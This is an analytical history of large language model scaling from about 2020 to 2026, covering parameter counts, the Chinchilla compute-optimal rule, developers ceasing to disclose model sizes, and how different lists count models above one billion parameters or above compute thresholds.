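Some of these models had received little training for their size. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) reviewed 26 Chinese models. PanGu-α, which Huawei and its partners released in April 2021, had 207 billion parameters and was trained on 2,048 of Huawei's own Ascend chips. The team stopped training after 40 billion tokens, less than a seventh of GPT-3's total, and Ding and Xiao count this among the signs that limited compute held some Chinese models back. Inspur's Yuan 1.0,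 released six months later, exceeded GPT-3 in both size and compute.

| Model | Total parameters | Design | Training compute (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | 175 billion | Dense | 1 |
| PanGu-α (Huawei and partners, April 2021) | 207 billion | Dense | 0.2 |
| Yuan 1.0 (Inspur, October 2021) | 245 billion | Dense | 1.1 |
| M6-10T (Alibaba, October 2021) | 10 trillion | Mixture of experts | 0.02 |

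Mixture-of-experts models reached the highest parameter counts because they can add parameters with little extra computation. Google built GShard, with 600 billion parameters, in 2020 and Switch-C, with 1.6 trillion, in 2021. Alibaba's M6-10T had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and, by Ding and Xiao's figures, used about 2% as much compute. Alibaba trained it for ten days on 512 V100 chips.

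The best-known and least informative of these announcements came in mid-2021, when the government-sponsored Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented WuDao 2.0, a family of separate models for text, images and other tasks. The academy gave its size as 1.75 trillion parameters, and English-language reports described it as the largest language model ever trained, but no paper clearly describes a model of that size.

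### The parameter gap

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) collects the parameter counts of 238 notable models since the 1950s for Epoch AI, whose own summary gives the number as 237. Model size doubled about every 39 months until 2018 and about every four months afterwards, if a single trend is fitted to all the later models. But many of these later models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and many had more than 70 billion, with very few in between.

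Model size doubled about every eight months below the gap, while the models above it, GPT-3 and its rivals, arrived as a group and stayed at about the same size. A single trend line through all the models hides this difference.

To test whether the gap arose by chance, the researchers simulated 10,000 histories in which model size grew exponentially with random variation, and found the widest gap in each. They estimated the chance of a gap as wide as the real one at around 1 in 100,000, which is too small for 10,000 simulations to measure directly. A more relevant figure is the 2% chance they found for language models alone, because the gap is mostly among those models.

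Villalobos and colleagues favour two explanations. The first is the engineering work needed to train larger models. One chip could train a model of 1 to 2 billion parameters, and one server with 8 or 16 chips could train a model of about 20 billion. Larger models had to run across several servers with slower connections between them, which took a good deal of new code and expertise. A team that had done that work had little reason to stop at 30 billion. The second is competition. GPT-3 was ten times larger than earlier models, so a team that wanted to beat it had to build something of similar size, while everyone else could save money by training much smaller models.

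The researchers are not confident in either explanation. Developers they wrote to did not mention the cost of using several servers as a major factor, although the volunteer group EleutherAI said it had stopped at 20 billion parameters so that its model could run on a single chip. The researchers did find evidence against a simpler explanation, that rich companies built the large models and everyone else built the small ones. The leading companies also built many models below the gap.

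Part of the gap also comes from how the researchers counted models. They recorded only the largest model in each publication, which left out a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. They also left out a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic because it did not meet their criteria for a notable model. The gap was already narrowing by 2022, and they expected it to close within a couple of years.

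### The first arguments that size brings risk

Until 2020 the debate about risk was mostly about whether to release a particular model. In March 2021 Bender, Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which asked how big was too big and whether developers should build ever larger models at all. They measured size by both parameters and training data.

Their central argument starts with the training data. Larger models need more text than anyone can read or document, and developers take it from the web, where some groups write far more than others. GPT-2's training text, for example, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in 2016 67% of American Reddit users were men. Filtering for GPT-3 then favoured text that resembled GPT-2's. Models trained on such text learn its prejudices. They also write fluently enough that readers see meaning and intention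 behind the words, and so trust the text when they shouldn't. They proposed budgeting for documentation and collecting only as much text as the budget covers.

They also objected to the environmental harm. Training can use a great deal of energy, and the people who suffer most from climate change often speak the languages that the models serve least. Finally, they thought researchers were spending too much effort on beating language-understanding tests that models could pass by manipulating the form of language without understanding its meaning.

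The dispute over the paper drew as much attention as what it said. On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, announced that the company had fired her after a disagreement about the paper. Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models* (2021) notes that searches for "large language models" jumped the following week.

The argument about data is strong but depends little on parameter count. OpenAI trained the smallest GPT-3, with 125 million parameters, on the same mixture of text as the largest, so both learned from the same undocumented material. The energy argument depends on compute, and the most striking figure Bender and colleagues cite for it, 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, comes from a run that included an automated search for a better model design. The worry about wasted research looks weaker in hindsight, because successors of the same models later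 did well on much harder tests.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), written by DeepMind researchers, describes 21 risks in six areas, including discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation and deliberate misuse, and marks each as already observed or only anticipated. In one observed case, GPT-3 completed an analogy in tests by matching "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time.

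Weidinger and colleagues trace such cases to how models are trained. Training rewards a model for accurately reproducing the patterns in its text, so a model can improve by its developer's measure while reproducing prejudice more faithfully. This is a reason to expect harm to grow with scale, but it is not a measurement of that growth, and they say that several of the risks also apply to smaller models. Their list leaves out dangers that would require capabilities several years ahead of their time, so it cannot support a claim for or against catastrophic risk.

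Ganguli and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, made the argument that depends most directly on model size. Developers can predict a larger model's loss, which encourages companies to build it, but they cannot predict what the model will be able to do at that loss. They may therefore release a model with harmful abilities they did not foresee. Testing a smaller model would not reveal these abilities, because the smaller model lacks them.

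Their main evidence is a set of sudden improvements. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on a broad test of knowledge where guessing would score 25%. All versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%.

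How sudden these jumps look depends partly on the scoring, because an addition counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a three-digit answer rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, its accuracy on the whole answer rises from 0.8% to 8% to 80%, so a fairly steady improvement in the digits looks like an abrupt one in the sums. There was also no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters to show how performance changed along the way. These points weaken the claim that abilities appear suddenly. They do less to weaken the claim that developers will miss new abilities, because a steady trend in an underlying skill is a useful warning only to someone who already knows to track that skill.

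They illustrated the second point with an experiment, asking language models to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would commit another offence. Nobody had built the models for this task, and they thought no language model should do it. A model with 52 billion parameters was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial program designed for the purpose. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, though COMPAS made such errors more often for both groups. Accuracy rose gradually with model size, and the ability would have gone unnoticed if nobody had tested for it.

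They also found that their models' text became steadily more toxic as the models grew. They measured toxicity with an automated scorer. Bender and colleagues had warned that this scorer tends to rate sentences as toxic merely because they mention certain minorities.

The researchers acknowledged that none of the sudden abilities in these examples was dangerous, so the idea that harmful abilities could appear just as unexpectedly was an inference. It was hard for outsiders to check, because the largest language model that anyone could freely download in early 2022 had 20 billion parameters, and the sudden abilities had appeared mostly in models several times that size.

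## 2022 and 2023: why parameter counts stopped tracking capability

Until 2022, a language model's parameter count was a reasonable rough indicator of its capability, because most developers of large models trained them on similar amounts of text. DeepMind researchers then showed that most of the largest models had too many parameters for the amount of text used to train them, and developers began building smaller models and training them on more text. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without stating its parameter count, and other leading companies also stopped publishing the parameter counts of their models.

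### The Chinchilla study

Before a large training run, a developer usually knows how much compute it can use, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so the same amount can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) asked which split gives the lowest loss. Developers had mostly been choosing larger models. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were each trained on 300 billion tokens, although Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was 60% larger. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

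The team trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one analysis they trained each size of model on four different amounts of text and found, for every level of compute, the run with the lowest loss. In another they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each. At every budget the loss fell as the models got larger, reached a minimum and then rose again, because the largest models had too little text to learn from. Lastly, they fitted one formula to all the runs:

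loss ≈ E + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The next term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the last is the error added by limited training.

In all three analyses, the best model size and amount of text both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text.

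Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how large each correction to the parameters is. Training works best if the corrections shrink gradually and become small just as the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and read the results of shorter training off partway through, while the corrections were still large. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. Kaplan and colleagues therefore overestimated how much text a small computing budget requires and underestimated how quickly that amount grows with the budget. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million.

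The result became known as a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues' table gives 20.2 billion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one with a trillion. The rule is approximate. For a model of GPT-3's size, the table gives 3.7 trillion tokens, but the paper's text gives 4.2 trillion. The paper also reports an implausibly narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent on model size in its fitted formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes intervals this narrow. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) notes that another group's models did best with a higher ratio. GPT-3, with 1.7 tokens per parameter, is still far below all the proposed ratios.

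### Gopher and Chinchilla

The analyses implied that the compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher was best suited to a model with between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text.

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, it answered 67.6% of questions correctly, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It beat Gopher in 51 of the subjects and did worse in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. It also outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG, which had more than seven times as many parameters, on almost every test they shared.

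The comparison is imperfect. Chinchilla's larger training set was more likely to contain test material, so the team gave more weight to tests such as MMLU, where they thought this was less of a problem. They also trained Chinchilla with a better method of updating its parameters, and they compared only one pair of models at full scale. Still, the smaller experiments had predicted the result before the team trained Chinchilla, so it was unlikely to be luck.

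Hoffmann and colleagues also generated 25,000 text samples from Chinchilla and scored them for toxicity with an automated tool. The average was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher, a difference they considered negligible. Ganguli and colleagues had reported that their models became steadily more toxic as they grew, but in DeepMind's models, neither adding parameters nor training more efficiently had much effect on the toxicity of unprompted text.

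### What the rule implies for earlier models

If a developer uses 20 tokens for each parameter, the formula for compute becomes:

training compute = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

GPT-3's training took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing by 120 and taking the square root gives about 51 billion parameters, which would need about one trillion tokens. OpenAI could have used the same compute to train a model less than a third as large on more than three times the text, and expected a lower loss. By the same calculation, Megatron-Turing NLG should have had about 85 billion parameters instead of 530 billion, and Huawei's PanGu-α about 20 billion instead of 207 billion.

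*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that following the new rule instead of Kaplan and colleagues' advice cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 for a model on the scale of GPT-2, and by a factor of four for one on the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022.

Parameter counts would have grown more slowly than compute even if every developer had followed the rule and published everything, because the best model size grows with the square root of compute. When compute grows 4.4-fold in a year, the best model size grows only about 2.1-fold.

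### Why developers went past the rule

*Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company also has to run the model for its users. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, against 6 in training, so three tokens of use take as much computation as one token of training. After 4.2 trillion tokens of use, running a model like Chinchilla would have taken more computation than training it. A smaller model needs less computation for each token, and extra training can partly make up for its size. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the 20-token rule recommends. They trained 47 models to check, and quality was still improving at 10,000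 tokens per parameter.

Meta had already made this choice in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of four models that it released to researchers. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that their 7-billion-parameter model kept improving after a trillion tokens, although Hoffmann and colleagues recommend about 200 billion for a model with 10 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests with a thirteenth of the parameters and about a quarter of the training compute, and it could run on a single chip. Longer training was not the only reason for these results, because the team had also adopted several design improvements from models that came after GPT-3.

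The largest LLaMA model nearly matches Chinchilla in size, with 65 billion parameters, and was trained on the same number of tokens, 1.4 trillion. It did better on most common-sense tests but a few points worse on MMLU. Touvron and colleagues suspect it scored lower on MMLU because they trained it on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while DeepMind had up to two terabytes of books. Two models can thus have almost the same size and training compute and still differ in what they are good at.

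Meta went much further with Llama 3 in 2024. The rule recommended about 200 billion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model, but Meta reported that performance kept improving with up to 15 trillion, according to the announcement as quoted in Interconnects' *Llama 3*. The table compares that model with earlier ones, and its compute figures come from counting operations.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (GPT-3 = 1) |
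|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | 40 billion | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.9 |
| LLaMA, 13-billion version | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 77 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3, 8-billion version | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 2.3 |

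The smallest model in the table used more compute than all but one of the others. Small models of similar size can also differ widely in compute. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 used about 18 times as much as the earlier 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

Post-training further weakens the link between size and capability. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter flagship on 15.6 trillion tokens, close to what its own scaling laws recommended, and then used that model to improve the smaller ones. A small model can therefore gain some of its ability from a much larger one.

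Parameter count still predicts how many facts a model has stored. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li argues that better training can fit more reasoning skill into the same number of parameters, but a fact that cannot be deduced, such as a founding date, takes up a certain amount of storage however good the training is. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active ones.

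### GPT-4 and the end of disclosure

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer trained to predict the next token and then adjusted using human feedback. It gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or training data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked competition above safety as a reason in an interview with The Verge, and said the company had been wrong to share its work openly. Jakub Pachocki, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, did tell Fortune (2023) that GPT-4's greater size and additional training data seemed to be part of the reason it improved on earlier models.

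Two months later, Google released PaLM 2 without publishing its parameter count. Its report, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2023), describes the largest version as "significantly smaller" than the largest PaLM but trained with more compute. Google found that PaLM 2 was much better than PaLM at translation and reasoning, among other tasks, despite being smaller.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose. In the 2025 edition, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself, including its size (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The average overall score fell from 58 to 41 out of 100 in a year. Part of the fall reflects stricter criteria, but some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs,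 for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey that uses Epoch AI's data on notable models, finds that reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years while estimated training compute has kept rising. It says the reported counts are "likely understating actual growth" because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of several of their most compute-intensive models.

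Both causes probably contribute to the flat line. Developers had good reasons to put extra compute into longer training instead of size, and the companies most likely to build very large models stopped reporting parameter counts. The chapter itself hints at the missing growth when it says that a model with 32 billion parameters has nearly 90 times fewer than xAI's Grok 4, which would give Grok 4 close to three trillion. By Li's estimates, which are based on models' factual knowledge, several closed models are plausibly larger than the largest open-weight model of April 2026, which had 1.6 trillion parameters. But these estimates can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so an estimate of one trillion could mean anything from about 330 billion to three trillion. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) takes a related approach and gives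 only lower bounds for 21 closed models.

### Training compute as the new yardstick

When developers stopped publishing model sizes, researchers already had another measure in training compute. Sevilla and colleagues used it for their 2022 history of the field because it was easier to quantify than data or better algorithms, the other two things they thought drove progress. They divided the history into three eras. From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, close to Moore's law. In the deep-learning era that followed, it doubled every six months. The large-scale era began in late 2015, with a doubling time of ten months, but that estimate rests on only 16 models and has an uncertainty range of about 8 to 17 months.

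When developers are secretive, outsiders can estimate compute more easily than parameter count because they can work from the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned AI supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, so the growth in machines is consistent with the estimated growth in training compute. Policy researchers also preferred compute for its link to spending and capability. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute makes up a large part of leading developers' spending, and that spending more on it has reliably made models more capable.

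Training compute is a better guide to capability than parameter count, but the models of 2022 and 2023 also show its limits. Chinchilla and Gopher used similar amounts of compute, yet their MMLU scores differed by 7.6 points. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 with a quarter of the compute. Compute estimates for the most secretive developers' models are also sometimes based on benchmark scores, so the upward trend in estimated compute partly reflects rising scores.

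### What the safety debate lost

Earlier claims that larger models were more dangerous relied on families of models with published sizes, such as the four versions of GPT-2 and the eight of GPT-3. Training was otherwise roughly the same within each family, so researchers could check whether a harmful behaviour grew with size. They cannot do this with leading closed models. If a closed model gives dangerous instructions and an open one does not, the cause might be size, training data or post-training, and nobody outside the company can tell which.

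OpenAI's researchers predicted GPT-4's score on short programming problems before its training had finished, by fitting a curve to the results of small models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were accurate for most levels of difficulty, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The researchers also found a reasoning task where extrapolation failed, because models had been getting worse with scale until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI called accurate prediction of capabilities important for safety. But it published its curves with GPT-4's compute set to 1 and no units, so nobody else could place another company's model on them or estimate what ten times the compute would bring.

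OpenAI had a safety argument for secrecy, since details of a successful model help others build one. It also said it would give more information to third parties who could advise it on the trade-off. But given how Sutskever ranked the reasons, it is doubtful that safety alone would have led to the same decision.

When companies stopped publishing parameter counts, outsiders lost fairly little, because after Chinchilla the count meant little without the amount of training text. It mattered more that companies withheld compute and data figures at the same time. Wan and colleagues found that compute and data are among the subjects companies disclose least about. They also found that no company adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

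## 2022 to 2026: counting the models above one billion parameters

In July 2022, a Chinese group called OpenBMB began a public list of models with at least one billion parameters. Eight months later, OpenAI declined to publish the size of GPT-4. A review article on AI security later used OpenBMB's list to make a chart showing rapid growth. Others counted large models over the same years using different rules, and their totals for 2025 alone range from 95 to more than a million.

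### BMList and the chart drawn from it

OpenBMB's *BMList* (2022) included only models with at least one billion parameters that had been made public in a paper, an article or a news item. Because a news item was enough, a model could qualify even if only its developer could use it or check its size. OpenBMB kept the entries in an online table that readers could sort by developer, language and field, and invited anyone to add to it. It also published charts, including one of the number of models over time. The group last updated the list's files on 30 June 2023.

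Huang and colleagues drew their chart from this source. In the caption they describe it as a "proportional representation" of model releases, but in the text they interpret it as showing a rising number of models. A chart of shares would show when the listed models came out, but not how many there were.

The chart cannot be used to test their account of the rise, which runs from Microsoft's investment in OpenAI to concern about security. It contains models and dates but nothing about money or hardware. The events they name as causes all fall between 2019 and 2021, before or during the steepest part of the rise, and the curve would also fit an account that left out any one of them. The chart has no data on harm either, so it cannot show whether more models mean more danger.

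Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, where Huang and three of the co-authors work, hosts a similar list on a platform called OpenI. The list uses the same cut-off but does not credit BMList, so it may differ from the data behind the chart. The number of entries rose from 4 in 2019 to 13 in 2020 and 65 in 2021, then levelled off at 61 in 2022. The last entry is ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022.

The four models from 2019 are GPT-2, Nvidia's Megatron-LM, Google's T5 and Salesforce's CTRL. The one older entry is a Google mixture-of-experts model from January 2017 with up to 137 billion total parameters. Models had therefore passed one billion parameters two years before GPT-2, if total parameters are the measure.

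The list's 2023 entries stop in May and include only 13 models. At least four of those are versions of Meta's LLaMA that other groups trained further, such as Stanford's Alpaca. A plot of the list would show a collapse in 2023, although the number of large models was growing quickly.

Several other features of the list affect the totals:

- One row can cover several models. Meta's OPT has seven sizes above one billion parameters in a single row. Counting every listed size separately turns the 61 entries for 2022 into at least 106 models.
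- Some rows are further-trained versions of models in other rows. OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3, and Google made Minerva from PaLM.
- Some sizes are rough guesses. ChatGPT appears with "~100B" parameters, although OpenAI had not published a figure.
- There are plain mistakes. One model from 2021 appears twice, and BlenderBot 3 has a date in August 2020, two years before Meta published it.

The entries also differ in kind. Alongside chatbots, the list includes OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech, and Meta's ESM-2, which models proteins.

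The list is more useful as a record of who could train such models. All four entries for 2019 came from American companies. By 2022 the developers included the Russian search company Yandex, the Chinese phone maker OPPO, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Carnegie Mellon University. Missing entries and wrong dates barely affect that finding, because a few reliable examples from each year are enough to support it.

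### Other lists and their rules

People who counted models above one billion parameters disagreed about which ones to include. In *A List of 1 Billion+ Parameter LLMs*, Rickard counted over 50 language models that people could download or use through an API. He left out private models and those known only from a paper, and noted that including models like Alpaca would raise the total. Foundation Model Tracker usually includes a model above one billion parameters if it is newly pre-trained or improves on the best existing performance. *Models Table*, a running list of language models, has a category for models that a lab has never released.

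*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), from Epoch AI, listed 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more each. The researchers began with leaderboards and public collections. They checked every model with at least one billion parameters in Papers With Code, a catalogue of research papers and their software, and every model of that size with over 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models. They also searched the web in 15 languages other than English. Searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, for terms such as "trillion parameter" found many models they had not known about.

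The count was 21 models from 2022 and 42 from 2023. Another 86 models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, may have passed the threshold, but their developers had not published enough to confirm it.

The article's summary gives 11 as the number of models that exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but the main text gives two, Google's Meena and GPT-3. Eleven is also too high for a running total, because the only earlier models on the list are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from 2017, which makes four by the end of 2020. The error makes growth to 81 models by early 2024 look about sevenfold instead of about twentyfold.

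Stanford HAI counts Epoch AI's notable models, which can be of any size. Its total rose from 50 in 2020 to 119 in 2023, then fell to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Malik's *70 Years of AI* counted 944 models for 2024 in Epoch AI's full database, which has no notability test. That is nearly ten times the notable total for that year.

The largest counts come from Hugging Face, where *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped 1.86 million models. By August 2026 the site had 2.96 million public model repositories, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes the company's own study. A repository is a page with the files for one version of a model.

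Few of these totals are broken down by size. *Global AI Model Trends 2025* (2025), by the technology consultancy TechInsights, reports that 52% of models on Hugging Face had fewer than one billion parameters and 0.04% had more than 256 billion. That leaves 48% with at least one billion, but the article does not make clear which total the percentages refer to. It projects 2.5 million models by the end of 2025, while its figures for separate categories imply a total of about 650,000. The number of models with at least one billion parameters would be about 1.2 million using the first total and about 310,000 using the second. Even the smaller figure is about 80 times the number of models in Epoch AI's full database.

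| Year | OpenI (1 billion parameters or more) | Rahman and colleagues (above 10^23 FLOP) | Stanford HAI (notable models, any size) | Stanford HAI (uploads to Hugging Face, any size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | 0 | 68 | – |
| 2020 | 13 | 2 | 50 | – |
| 2021 | 65 | – | 78 | – |
| 2022 | 61 (to November) | 21 | 91 | 71,000 |
| 2023 | 13 (to May) | 42 | 119 | 321,000 |
| 2024 | – | – | 98 | 751,000 |
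| 2025 | – | – | 95 | 1,181,000 |

In 2025 uploads to Hugging Face rose by more than half, while the number of notable models fell slightly.

### Why the counts disagree

Much of the difference comes from how models are selected. The notability criteria favour companies, because an expensive training run or many users is enough for a model to qualify. Stanford HAI reports that companies built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities working alone built one. On Hugging Face, industry's share of development fell from around 70% before 2022 to roughly 37% in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026).

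Counting only notable models also leaves out many large ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) says that at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, but only 156 of them were notable. The other 168 had used enough compute to be near the record in 2020, but by 2025 that no longer made them stand out.

Another cause is variants. Developers publish the same model at several stages of training and in several file formats, and other people then adapt it. For example, OpenBMB, the group that started BMList, offers its 2026 model *MiniCPM5-1B* in five versions. Three come from successive stages of training and so have different parameter values, and two are conversions for particular software. A partner project offers nine more, each adapted to a different maker's chips. Under its rules, BMList would probably have listed all of these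 as one entry, whereas Hugging Face has a separate page for each version.

By August 2026 Hugging Face had 151,448 models derived from Qwen, a popular family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The AI Wire. Alibaba's team had published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to one format commonly used to run models on personal computers. Across the site, 1.5% of pages account for 99.2% of downloads. A rise in the number of repositories is therefore weak evidence that more organisations can train a model from scratch.

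Epoch AI tries to avoid this in its counts. Where a family has several sizes, it prefers to record the one that used the most compute. For its 2025 projections it also ignored later training, so it counted V3 and R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek had made R1 by training V3 further. This makes sense for counting large training runs, but it hides differences between models. R1 is a reasoning model and V3 is not, so someone worried about what models can do might want to count both.

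Late reporting makes the counts for the most recent years too low. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Its database grew from 3,545 models in June 2026 to 3,731 in the copy that Epoch AI's *Records* describes. Developers may also announce a model long after they finish training it, and outsiders can't count models that are never announced. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2025), a chart of Epoch AI's large-scale models, covers only part of 2025 in its final column. It also counts a model once in every field it belongs to, so adding up the fields gives too high a total.

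These delays matter for the apparent fall in notable models after 2023. Stanford HAI counts only three fewer in 2025 than in 2024, and its data come from a copy of the database made on 12 February 2026, six weeks after the year ended. It also warns that totals can change between editions because Epoch AI keeps adding both new and older models.

Stanford HAI's own figures show how large such changes can be. Its report gives 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, while its web page for the same chapter, *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 and 35. The web page does not explain the difference, but both numbers are about 17 or 18% higher, as one would expect if the page used a different copy of the database. The higher figures also fit poorly with the report's total of 95, because they leave room for only one model from elsewhere and the report lists nine. The United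 States has about 1.7 times as many models as China in both versions, but the claim that output fell in 2025 is much less certain.

Developers' secrecy affects counts by size more than counts by notability. Epoch AI has no parameter count for more than a third of the models in its database. Filtering the database for models above one billion parameters would exclude all of these, including closed models widely known to be far larger than that. The filter would miss more of the leading models in recent years, because their developers have become more secretive. Some companies also sell chatbots without saying whose model they use. Rahman and colleagues could not tell whether some of Microsoft's chatbots ran on GPT-4 or on Microsoft's own model. A count of products would have included GPT-4 many times.

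These causes can change the count greatly even when all the numbers come from the same database. Epoch AI's data have produced four totals for 2023: 42 models above 10^23 FLOP in the 2024 list, 44 notable models with a known compute figure and 70 notable base models in the 2025 projections, and 119 notable models in Stanford HAI's 2026 report. Base models here are those that involved a new training run, so the increase from 70 to 119 probably reflects both further-trained versions of existing models and late additions to the database.

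### A fixed line while models grow

Even a perfect list would have a further problem, because a fixed threshold means something different each year. The number of models above a line depends on two things:

models above the line = models released that year × share of them above the line

Epoch AI found that the distribution of training compute across models, relative to the largest training run, has stayed fairly consistent since 2010. A few models come close to the largest run, and many use far less. If the largest run grows and this pattern holds, compute rises across the whole distribution, so more models cross a fixed threshold each year even if developers release no more models than before.

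The threshold of 10^23 FLOP was about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. By February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, it was less than a thousandth of the record.

Between 2020 and 2023, the number of notable models released each year rose from 50 to 119, or 2.4-fold, while the number above 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 to 42, or 21-fold. If the release of more models raised both counts by the same factor, it explains a 2.4-fold rise in the second count, and the remaining ninefold rise comes from models becoming larger. This estimate is rough because the two groups overlap only in part and the second count started at two.

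The one-billion-parameter threshold has become dated in the same way. In 2019, a model of 1.2 billion parameters was the largest that Nvidia's team tested on a single data-centre chip. OpenBMB started its list to show the trend of "big models", but four years later it described its own MiniCPM5-1B, which meets the size rule with 1.08 billion parameters, as a model for devices with limited resources. At two bytes each, those parameters take up about 2.2 gigabytes, and OpenBMB offers an animated desktop pet that runs on the model. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports that a compressed model with 4.7 billion parameters fits entirely on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

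MiniCPM5-1B also barely meets that rule. About 401 million of its parameters are in the part that converts tokens into lists of numbers, and without them it has 680 million. The choice of which parameters to count makes an even larger difference for mixture-of-experts models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, sorts models by total parameters, so DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion total and 37 billion active, goes into the group above 250 billion. By active parameters, it would be in the group between 10 and 50 billion.

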